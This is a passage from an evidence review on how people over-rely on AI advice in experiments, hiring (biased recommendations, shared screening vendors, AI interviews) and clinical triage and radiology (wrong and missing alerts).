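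Their three preregistered experiments had 1,372 participants and used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o alongside each question. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification.

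In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot, which they opened on a little over half the questions. Those who opened it followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right, while people with the chatbot available got 71.0% right when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. People with the chatbot were more confident in their answers than people working alone (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

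The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's harm, because many of these people would have chosen the same tempting wrong answer without it. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is the better estimate. It includes questions on which people never opened the chatbot, so the harm to those who did was probably greater.

The idea that people stopped thinking is also an inference. Shaw and Nave recorded only people's answers, and someone who read the justification carefully and found it persuasive would have given the same answers. People rejected wrong advice nearly three times as often as right advice, so some of them were evaluating the advice.

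If people accept wrong advice mainly to save effort, paying them for accuracy should help. In the third experiment (450 people), one group earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. That group rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the other group, and followed right advice slightly more often. Effort therefore matters a good deal, but people in the rewarded group still got only 45.5% right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a question they answered without it. Because the experiment changed pay and feedback together, it doesn't show how much each contributed.

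*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The experiments changed participants' pay without adding feedback. The researchers chose details that an AI was likely to get wrong, and the AI they used nearly always did.

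In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without the AI and 6% of the time with it. In a later experiment, average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 while the share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%. When people earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, they asked the AI for help a little less often (4.9 times in six questions, down from 5.4) and got 17% right, compared with 33% for people in the same situation without the AI. The stakes were small, but as in Shaw and Nave's result, money restored some of the lost accuracy and left much of the gap.

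A triage nurse who says "I don't know" usually fetches a more senior colleague. If an AI's recommended triage level makes her less likely to notice that she is unsure, the patient is less likely to get that second opinion. No film trivia experiment has shown this, but it could plausibly harm patients even when the nurse would not have chosen the right level on her own.

### Time pressure

Shaw and Nave's second experiment found little sign that time pressure causes over-reliance. It gave 228 people 30 seconds per question and another 257 as long as they liked. The time limit made people less accurate on the question they answered alone (32.6% right, compared with 46.9% without the limit), but it did not make them more likely to accept wrong advice. Those who consulted the chatbot followed wrong answers 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it.

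The result may not apply to a busy clinic, because participants had to use some of their 30 seconds to type a question and read the reply. On a triage screen, the recommendation appears automatically, and the nurse spends time only if she questions it. The experiment does show that people accept wrong advice even without time pressure, since participants with unlimited time still accepted about three-quarters of the wrong answers they asked for.

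### The first answer on the screen

People's estimates move towards a number they have just seen, even when they know it is meaningless. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated this effect, called anchoring, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune for participants, then asked them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Participants had no reason to think the wheel was an expert, and following it saved them no effort.

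An AI's score is a stronger anchor than an arbitrary number because it usually contains information. A recruiter who sees a score of 60 before she opens an application can't easily tell how much of her own rating of 55 came from the application. Paying her to be careful may not help if she believes the 55 is her own view.

The first answer may also change what people look for. Someone who has read "pneumonia" may search an X-ray for signs of pneumonia and stop on finding one. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, suggest that anchoring and this confirmatory search may both explain why physicians accepted wrong diagnoses in their experiment. They tested neither explanation directly, but wrong advice was especially harmful in two cases where the abnormality was behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. Readers often overlook these areas, and a physician who already had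 a diagnosis had less reason to check them.

Dell'Acqua's click counts measure search more directly, and they suggest the opposite. Recruiters with the 85% AI opened as many sections of each résumé as those without AI. But people can look at information without taking it in, as the pilots who remembered nonexistent signals showed. An employer that uses clicks or time on a page to prove that staff review applications properly could miss recruiters who open sections without absorbing them.

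### Confident wording

A colleague who is guessing tends to hesitate, and people rely on that cue. LLMs usually write fluently whether or not they are right, so the cue is missing. Shaw and Nave's chatbot stated its wrong answers confidently to every participant, so their experiments can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of having an answer at all. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they also didn't test whether a human-like manner encourages surrender.

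In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues varied the wording of AI answers. They gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. An impersonal hedge ("It's not clear, but") had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Confident wording therefore seems to cause some over-reliance by itself, though hedging did not eliminate the problem. People also over-rely on rankings and triage levels, which have no confident or hedged wording.

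### Shared responsibility

A nurse may check a recommendation less carefully if she thinks the vendor, the hospital and the doctor are also responsible for it. Psychologists have shown this kind of effect between people. In Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), students heard what sounded like another student having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who believed they alone could hear it, 85% reported it before it ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening.

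The evidence that software spreads responsibility in the same way is much weaker. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes accountability for AI-supported decisions as diffused across developers, the organisations that deploy the tools and the people who use them, but this description comes from a conceptual comparison, not the review's findings. The older flight simulations are suggestive at best. In Skitka's experiment, a second person at the controls did not help, perhaps because each left the checking to the other, but two people with the same habits would also have missed the same events.

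People can over-rely on AI even when they don't share responsibility with colleagues. Participants in the chatbot experiments worked alone and still accepted wrong answers. Shared responsibility may make over-reliance worse in a hospital or a large recruitment team.

### Whether machines are special

Most of these causes would apply equally to advice from a person. Gaube and colleagues tested whether the source matters by giving the same advice two different labels. In their study, 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine each diagnosed eight chest X-rays, with a suggested diagnosis beside every one. Human experts had written all the suggestions, and each participant saw six that were right and two that were wrong. Half the participants read that the advice came from an AI, and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

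The label on the advice made no significant difference to the physicians' accuracy. Whichever source they thought the advice came from, radiologists did about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians did about 38% better. Among the radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, and another 28% rejected all the wrong advice. Among the other physicians, 42% gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, and 17% rejected all the wrong advice. A small effect of the label remains possible, particularly among the other physicians (p = 0.08).

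There was no group without advice, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from right advice helping and how much from wrong advice doing harm. The comparison between labels doesn't depend on this. It suggests that automation bias is at least partly a general tendency to go along with advice that arrives before people have made up their own minds. Human advice usually arrives later, because physicians normally look at a case before deciding whether to ask a colleague, as Gaube and colleagues point out.

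Radiologists rated the same advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but they relied on it just as much. The ratings were reversed in a follow-up that used only correct advice, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, where physicians rated advice labelled as AI higher than advice labelled as human. Staff complaints about the software are therefore not good evidence to a manager that staff are checking it.

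### When people distrust algorithms

In other experiments, people reject software that they ought to follow. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Their participants chose to stake a bonus on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the person.

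In Dell'Acqua's model, this aversion can only help, because it leads recruiters to study more applications and studying always reveals the truth. In his experiment, which drops that assumption, recruiters who doubted the perfect AI lost about 15 points of accuracy. More experienced recruiters gained less from the perfect AI than others did (10.9 points against 16.8) but more from the 75%-accurate AI (3.1 points against 0.4). Dell'Acqua suggests that experienced recruiters are more willing to think for themselves, which helps only when the AI makes mistakes they can spot.

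Seeing an AI make mistakes doesn't always deter people from using it. Shaw and Nave rewarded one group of participants and told them after each question whether they had been right. The chatbot was wrong half the time, but this group followed its right answers more often than the other group did, probably because they could work out the answers themselves and so reject the bad advice and keep the good. Dietvorst's participants were choosing between forecasters and couldn't tell in advance which forecasts would be wrong, so they could only decide whether to trust the model as a whole.

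Over-reliance is therefore most likely where the advice comes first, its mistakes are hard to see, and nobody learns how the case turned out. Aversion is more likely where people have watched the software fail, particularly if they are confident in their own expertise and can't tell its good advice from its bad. Applicant screening strongly favours over-reliance, because recruiters never learn how well the people the software wrongly rejected would have done the job. Emergency department staff can go from over-reliance to aversion in an afternoon if they see a patient the software placed at level 4 collapse in the waiting room.

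## Hiring: what recommendations and AI interviews do to human choices

Recruiters often have more applicants who could do the job than interview places, and an AI's recommendation is an easy tiebreaker. If the AI favours one racial group, a recruiter may end up favouring it too, without turning down anyone she thought was better.

### Choosing three of five

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this in the University of Washington experiment, reported in *No Thoughts Just AI*. The 528 participants each read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White, and two were of the same other race, either Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's experimental group. Names and memberships of student and heritage associations signalled race, and all the candidates were men. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified,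 to check whether participants were reading. Half the jobs were high-status, such as construction manager, and half were low-status, such as housekeeper.

To make the four qualified candidates comparable, the researchers had ChatGPT write eight work histories for each job, asked 40 other people to rate them, and kept the four with the most similar ratings.

Participants made their first choice without AI. They then made three more, in random order, with recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The neutral version recommended one White candidate and one from the other group, while the severe version recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For the moderate version, the researchers measured how strongly three real language models favoured White candidates in similar résumés, then copied that bias or reversed it.

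Anyone who picked three of the four qualified candidates had to take two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often people chose both White candidates across 1,526 scenarios.

| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favoured White candidates | 90% | 85% |
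| Moderately favoured the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favoured the other group | 9% | 14% |

Wilson and colleagues summarise this as people favouring the AI's preferred group up to 90% of the time. The group could only get one or two of the three interview places, so the 90% isn't its share of interviews. For high-status jobs, severe bias towards White candidates raised each White candidate's chance of an interview from about 75% to 95%, and cut each non-White candidate's chance from about 75% to 55%.

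The effect is still large. Under the "four-fifths rule", US regulators look for possible discrimination when one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. Here the ratio would be 58%, or 71% with the moderate bias taken from real models.

Participants could have produced much of this pattern simply by choosing the two people the AI recommended and adding one more. Doing so would give each group a majority of the three about half the time if the AI were neutral, and the favoured group a majority every time if it were severely biased.

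### What this says about recruiters

Following the AI didn't lead these participants to choose weaker candidates, because the candidates were equally good. A participant who suspected that the AI had information she lacked had a sensible reason to use its recommendation to choose between them. She also had little chance of spotting the bias, since she saw only one moderately biased set of recommendations and one severely biased set. Seeing the harm requires counting choices across many shortlists, which a single reviewer doesn't do.

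The experiment therefore can't show whether people would pass over a clearly better candidate because an AI recommended someone else. It also doesn't measure over-reliance in the usual sense, since no recommendation of a qualified candidate was wrong on the merits.

The participants weren't professional recruiters. They came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and each received $8.65. The researchers excluded the 15% of the original 2,300 trials in which participants picked the unqualified candidate, and another 429 because of an error in the recommendations. Recruiters should be better at rejecting an obviously unsuitable applicant, but they may not read more carefully. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent only 20 to 30 seconds on each résumé, while these participants had nearly a minute.

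Expertise also helps less when candidates are similarly qualified, as many will be in a pool of hundreds. Even a recruiter who knows the job well would have little basis for choosing between them, so a biased AI recommendation would probably influence her too. In the experiment, people with hiring experience weren't noticeably more resistant to the AI, although few of them are likely to have recruited for a living.

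People with a low opinion of the AI could still be swayed by its bias. Among participants who rated its recommendations as poor, severe bias against White candidates for high-status jobs still cut the share choosing mostly White candidates by 44.6 percentage points. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it went against them. They may have recognised the stereotypical bias but missed the other kind. These comparisons were exploratory, so the findings need testing in another experiment.

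Before seeing the résumés, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Their choices were up to 13 points less stereotypical, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The result also pools choices made with and without AI, so it doesn't show that the test protects people from a biased AI in particular.

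### One vendor, many employers

Wilson's participants at least saw all five résumés. Many applicants whom the pymetrics software did not recommend probably never had their applications read by a person. The Stanford study of that software shows how people can fail to notice which kinds of applicants it tends to recommend.

Across all 4.2 million applications, the software passes the four-fifths rule. It recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But averages across 156 employers can hide large disparities in particular jobs. If a tool recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the overall rates for men and women could still be equal.

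Bommasani and colleagues therefore checked each position separately. They found statistically significant breaches of the rule against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. (Stanford HAI's summary calls these shares of applicants, but they are shares of applications.)

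Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, so the count is incomplete. A breach can start an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The result is still striking because the software scored applicants on how they played games, without using their names, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model.

The study also found that the same people kept being turned down. The vendor reuses an applicant's game results, so two employers' models will tend to produce the same recommendation if they give similar weight to the same features of her play. In 142 pairs of employers, both used at least one identical model, which would give her exactly the same score each time. If she played badly because she had flu, that result could count against her at other employers for most of a year.

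Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If four separate judges each rejected applicants at random at the software's average rate of 41.8%, only about 3% of applicants would be rejected all four times. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% still got no recommendation. Some of the same researchers had predicted this in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), which argued that employers who share parts of a system will tend to reject the same people.

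A higher rate of repeated rejection than chance would produce doesn't prove that the software misjudged anyone. Good recruiters working separately would also agree about weak applicants, and Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of the applicants' ability.

They compared their results with an earlier experiment where economists sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. The rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the economists designed the résumés to be about equally appealing. Employers had little difference in quality to agree on, so we would expect their rejections to look independent whether or not they used the same software.

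*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that if the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people end up without a job whether employers use one algorithm or many. That seems right, but it also matters who those people are. Employers that share a vendor may repeat each other's mistakes about an applicant, who would have a fresh chance with each employer if they judged separately.

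In a simulation, Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 models, but those applying to a realistic range of jobs needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Most people in the data applied only once, so repeated rejection by this vendor's models affected a small share of them. It would affect a larger share if a few vendors came to dominate an industry.

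### When AI asks the questions

AI can also help recruiters without recommending anyone. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied a company that used an AI voice agent to interview applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The company received about 70,000 applications between March and June 2025. Eligible applicants were randomly assigned to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with the AI, or a choice between the two. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the results of a language and reasoning test, then decided whether to offer a job.

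Out of every 1,000 applicants:

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 | 12% |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 46 | 54 | 17% |

All three differences were statistically significant, and the company's recruiters hadn't expected them. In a survey, 48% predicted that AI interviews would lower retention, and 13% predicted they would raise it.

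The last row covers only people who started work, and 82% of them were still there a month later in both groups. AI interviews led to more people starting, but those who started were no more likely to stay. This is still a good result for the company. If recruiters had become more lenient towards people the AI interviewed, we might expect the extra hires to leave sooner, and there is no sign of that in the first month. The results don't show how well anyone did the job.

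The AI seems to have helped mainly by asking more of the questions. Recruiters and the AI worked from the same guide, with up to 14 topics, but the typical AI interview covered nine and the typical human one covered five. Recruiters ended interviews early much more often than the AI did, after deciding that an applicant didn't meet a requirement. But 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% had technical failures.

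The trial didn't include human interviewers who stuck to the guide, and they might have done just as well. Recruiters also judged their own interviews in the human group, whereas in the AI group they judged interviews they hadn't conducted. They gave applicants interviewed by AI higher interview scores, but relied less on the interview and more on the language test when deciding. Part of the benefit might come from having someone other than the interviewer judge the applicant, which an employer could do without AI.

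After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company. The trial is still the strongest evidence here in favour of AI in hiring, because it was large and randomised and followed people into the job. But it supports using AI to collect information for a human decision, which is different from giving a recruiter a score to accept or reject.

In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) studied about 37,000 applicants for a junior software job. They randomly assigned 70% of them to an AI video interview that rated their skills. Recruiters used the AI's reports to choose 35 finalists from this group, and used résumés to choose 35 from the rest. Other interviewers, who didn't know which route each finalist had taken, then interviewed all 70. Of the finalists from the AI route, 54% passed, compared with 34% from the résumé route.

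That 20-point gain is a difference of 19 people against 12. Its standard error is 12 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 43, and the true effect could be zero or very large. The paper's table marks the gain as significant at the 5% level, but it isn't on the usual two-sided test. When the researchers adjusted for differences in the finalists' backgrounds, the estimate rose to 26 points and narrowly reached significance, but with only 70 people, different outcomes for a few of them could change that. Two of the four authors work for micro1, which makes the system.

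Recruiters on the résumé route also saw a score from keyword-matching software, so the comparison wasn't between AI and unaided people either. A long AI interview did better than a quick automated scan of a résumé, which is believable but not surprising.

Aka and colleagues also looked at LinkedIn profiles five months later. Among applicants who had passed the AI interview, 23% had found a new job, compared with 18% of those with the top résumé score. But applicants who completed the interview and failed it found new jobs at about the same rate as those who passed. Only 24% of those invited completed the 40-minute interview, and those who did were probably looking hard for work, so it may have identified keen applicants more than skilled ones.

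### How well people choose without AI

Success in that trial meant impressing a human interviewer in the final test, which is an imperfect guide to who will do the job well. Psychologists measure an interview's validity as the correlation between interviewers' ratings and people's later job performance, where 0 means the ratings predict nothing and 1 means they predict performance perfectly.

How well an interview predicts job performance depends heavily on the kind of interview. In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same questions, and interviewers score the answers against a set standard. In an unstructured one, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and forms an overall impression. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, put the validity of structured interviews at 0.42 and that of unstructured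 ones at 0.19. Schmidt and Hunter's widely quoted 1998 estimates were 0.51 and 0.38. The newer figures are lower largely because Sackett and colleagues thought earlier researchers had adjusted too much for employers being able to measure the performance only of people they hired.

Suppose an employer interviews two applicants chosen at random and picks the one with the higher rating. If ratings and performance both follow a bell curve, she picks the better worker about 64% of the time when the interview's validity is 0.42. At a validity of 0.19, she does so about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. An employer who relies on unstructured conversations therefore has little accuracy to lose by relying on software instead.

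In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied how managers at 15 companies hired when they had both their own impressions and a test score. The companies were hiring for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. Managers had relied on interviews and résumés until the companies introduced an online test, which rated each applicant green, yellow or red. The companies encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

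Turnover was a serious problem, and the median worker who left had stayed only 99 days. After a location introduced the test, its new hires stayed about 25% longer. Managers could ignore the test, but using it improved their results.

Hoffman and colleagues then counted exceptions, where a manager hired a lower-rated applicant and passed over a higher-rated one. Some applicant pools allow more exceptions than others, so the researchers divided the number of exceptions by the maximum possible. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. That makes two exceptions, because she chose one yellow over two greens. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so her exception rate is one-third. The average rate was 22%.

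A manager who makes many exceptions may know a lot about her applicants, or she may have poor judgement or favour people for reasons unrelated to the job. Hoffman and colleagues reasoned that if managers mostly make exceptions because they have good information, those who make more of them should hire better people. Instead, managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even among managers whose applicants had similar test scores.

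Managers who made exceptions might have been accepting shorter stays to get faster workers. The researchers had data on output per hour for about a quarter of hires, and found no evidence that more exceptions went with higher productivity. Workers the test rated green, yellow and red produced about the same amount per hour, so the test predicted how long people would stay but not how fast they would work.

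The study was observational, and its data don't show who received an offer. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one declined an offer therefore looks the same as a manager who ignored the greens. A location that good applicants avoid might have both more apparent exceptions and faster turnover. The researchers compared managers within the same location, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Their result is about managers who often make exceptions, so it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake, or that the companies would have done best by following the test every time.

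### When an override is likely to help

A recruiter should compare the strength of her own evidence with the strength of the software's. Suppose a test picks the better of two applicants 65% of the time, but after interviewing both, she prefers the one it ranked lower. If her interviews were unstructured and pick the better applicant 56% of the time, the test's choice has about a 59% chance of being the better applicant. If they were structured and right 64% of the time, that chance falls to about 51%. This assumes that she and the test make their mistakes independently. If she saw the test result before the interviews and it influenced her impression, her opinion adds less than these figures suggest.

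An ordinary good impression is therefore rarely enough to justify an override. Like the triage nurse, the hiring manager usually needs to know something that the software didn't measure. That might be a sample of the applicant's work, the lack of a licence the job requires, or a reason to think his score is wrong, such as a games session that crashed halfway through. Charm or a shared hobby usually doesn't qualify. Hoffman and colleagues cite research showing that shared leisure interests were among the most important influences on hiring at elite professional firms.

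She may also have good reason to depart from a score that predicts the wrong thing. The pymetrics models give higher scores to applicants who play the games as current staff do, and an employer may want someone different. But she should be able to say what she is looking for and how this applicant shows it, and apply the same standard to the other applicants, because otherwise she could use "we need something different" to justify any preference.

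Having recruiters override the AI's recommendations is a poor way to correct racial bias. A recruiter with five similar résumés can't tell whether the AI preferred two of them because of race, and if she guesses, she may add her own bias. The employer has to compare selection rates by race for each position, correct the tool, and let her see the applicants it rejected.

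## Clinical intake and diagnosis: what wrong and missing alerts do

Hospitals can check their decisions more easily than employers can, but few studies have recorded what nurses and doctors did with a suggested urgency level and then checked the result. *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, a review by Hong, Crowder and colleagues of tools for emergency triage nurses, describes the effects on patients as poorly defined. The clearest experiments on wrong advice come from diagnosis, mainly radiology, so applying them to intake is partly guesswork.

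### When staff change the suggested urgency

A Mayo Clinic telephone line provides a large record of physicians changing the urgency level that software recommended. The software uses fixed rules, not AI, to turn a caller's answers into a recommendation, from home care to an immediate 911 call. *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety* (Fogelson, Russi and colleagues, 2026) covers 15,196 calls to this service in which a nurse had asked an emergency physician for a second opinion. The physicians agreed with the software in 56% of cases, chose something less urgent in 34% and something more urgent in 10%.

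It is harder to say whether those changes were right. Fogelson and colleagues checked who came to one of the health system's emergency departments within 72 hours. Of the patients whom physicians had moved down, 32.1% came, and the department sent 92.2% of those who came home. Of the patients moved up, 72.7% came, and the department sent 88.5% of those home.

Based on the paper's counts, about 2.5% of patients moved down were admitted, placed under observation or transferred to another hospital, compared with about 7% of those moved up and about 7% of those whose level the physician didn't change. This suggests the physicians were mostly moving the right people down. But someone who follows advice to stay at home is less likely to be examined and admitted, and the study didn't count deaths, intensive care admissions or missed diagnoses.

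Physicians changed 44% of the software's recommendations, but this is not an estimate of how often the software is wrong. They changed some recommendations for other reasons. If the software recommended that a caller see someone within four hours and the clinic was about to close, the physician had to send her to the emergency department or let her wait longer. The nurses also chose which calls to pass on to physicians, so those calls may not be typical of the line, which now takes more than 400,000 a year.

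The closest evidence for an AI tool comes from the three emergency departments in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*. In the 180 days after the departments introduced the system, nurses placed 35.4% of patients at the two least urgent levels, up from 23.9% in the 180 days before. The share at level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%, and the share at the two most urgent levels fell from about 27% to 25%. The median visit was 19 minutes shorter, and the researchers attribute about 16 of those minutes to the software.

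The software probably changed many of the nurses' decisions, although in the second period the departments also saw more patients, who may have been less ill. These totals can't show how often nurses overrode a recommendation, or whether they were right to.

Moving patients to less urgent triage levels may well correct a real problem. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning*, a study of an LLM triage system, cites US data in which staff rated patients too urgent in 28.9% of encounters (over-triage) and not urgent enough in 3.3% (under-triage). Software that makes nurses less cautious could prevent much of the over-triage but slightly increase under-triage, which can kill patients. A hospital would have trouble noticing that increase. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 3.3% to 4.3%, it would need to review about 5,700 patients from before the change and as many from after it.

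### Comparing the tools with staff

In other studies, the AI and the staff rate the same patients separately. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared the triage levels that nurses and two chatbots gave about 1,500 children with those given by physicians. ChatGPT-4o agreed with the physician for 76.1% of the children, the nurses for 53.1%, and Grok 3 for 47.0%. A chatbot might therefore do better or worse than a hospital's nurses, depending on which one the hospital chose.

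The study treats the physician's level as correct, so a nurse who noticed something the physician missed would score as wrong. *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* (Alomari, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025), a study of 138 patients in Riyadh, has a similar problem because a senior consultant settled the cases where ChatGPT and the physicians disagreed. It also left out patients who needed immediate resuscitation, who are usually the easiest to recognise but for whom a mistake would be most serious.

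A tool can also make fewer errors of one kind than nurses do and more of the other. *Current landscape and research gaps in artificial intelligence for ophthalmic nursing* describes a system for eye emergencies that identified 94.5% of urgent patients, compared with 96.4% for nurses, and 42.4% of non-urgent patients, compared with 25.1% for nurses. The system would therefore miss about two more of every 100 urgent patients than the nurses would, and spare about 17 more of every 100 non-urgent patients an urgent appointment. Which is better depends on how much harm a clinic thinks a missed urgent case does, and on how many of its patients are urgent.

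Patients sometimes complete a symptom questionnaire before they reach a nurse. *Triage Accuracy and the Safety of User-Initiated Symptom Assessment* (2024) compared the Omaolo symptom checker with nurses on 877 assessments. The checker and the nurses chose exactly the same urgency in 53.7% of cases. Many of the disagreements were small or erred on the side of caution, so the researchers still rated 97.6% of the checker's recommendations as safe.

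A 2026 review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates from 8% to 29%. The 2% comes from a study that counted under-triage only where it could cause harm, so it isn't comparable with the 17.2%. None of the studies reported a serious adverse event caused by the AI. This offers limited reassurance, because even a perfectly monitored study with no such events in 877 assessments couldn't rule out a rate of one in 300.

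LLMs can also take the history themselves. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues at Google (2025) tested one that interviewed actors playing patients in a text chat, then drafted a diagnosis and plan for a primary care doctor to review. Across 60 acted cases, it gathered better histories than clinicians working under the same restrictions, which barred giving patients individual advice, and the reviewed decisions were better too. The clinicians weren't used to working this way, so the comparison probably understates their ability.

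Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024) studied a chatbot that collects information from people referring themselves to talking therapy in England. Referrals rose by 15% in services that used it and by 6% in similar services that didn't. Most of the researchers worked for the company that makes the chatbot. These figures measure access to care and don't show whether therapists notice when the chatbot has misjudged someone's risk.

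### Wrong suggestions

Researchers usually have to plant mistakes to see what happens when an AI's advice is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that guides what happens to the patient next. Each mammogram appeared beside a rating that supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen all the ratings. They made the first ten correct, to build confidence in the system, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

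| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had practised for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). When the AI's suggestion was wrong, they did much better than the others but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

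The advice clearly had a large influence. But every participant received a suggestion, as in the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, so the 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists doesn't measure the harm from wrong suggestions alone.

The supposed AI was right on 28 of the 40 test mammograms, or 70%. If the rates in the table apply to those 40, inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time and very experienced ones about 71%. The inexperienced group would then have scored higher by accepting every suggestion, because they rejected some of the correct ones.

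Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high. In a clinic, this would lead to unnecessary tests and frightened patients more often than to missed cancers.

A smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), did include a reading without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery that can burst. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers judged the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

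This is better evidence that wrong advice changes people's minds, because the same readers judged the same scans both ways. Each group had too few readers to show that very experienced readers are immune to it, and the experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment clearly weren't.

### Missing alerts

A false mark at least shows the reader where to look, but if the AI misses something, the reader has to find it without the software's help.

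*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do this. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they examined the same mammograms with a commercial AI product from Lunit, which marked suspicious regions and gave each a score. The researchers had deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. It missed cancer in 14 cases and marked something in a healthy woman in another 14.

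Of the 14 cancers the AI missed, the typical reader found about ten without the AI (median sensitivity 71%) and five or six with it (39%). Readers' misses with the AI were omission errors, and most were avoidable, since they had been able to see many of these cancers six weeks earlier.

Surprisingly, the false marks seem to have made readers more accurate. Without the AI, readers correctly cleared 21% of the healthy women whose mammograms it had marked, and with the AI they cleared 39%. This may be because the AI gave many of the marks low scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without the AI, but only two did with the AI. They may have taken a score of 10 to mean that the region was nothing to worry about.

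The order of the sessions could also explain part of the result, and this matters more for interpreting the study. Every reader worked without the AI first. If they were less inclined to recall women the second time, for whatever reason, they would have cleared more healthy women and found fewer cancers. Giving half the readers the AI first would have helped to separate this from the effect of the software. The drop from 71% to 39% is large enough that the AI probably caused much of it, but perhaps not all.

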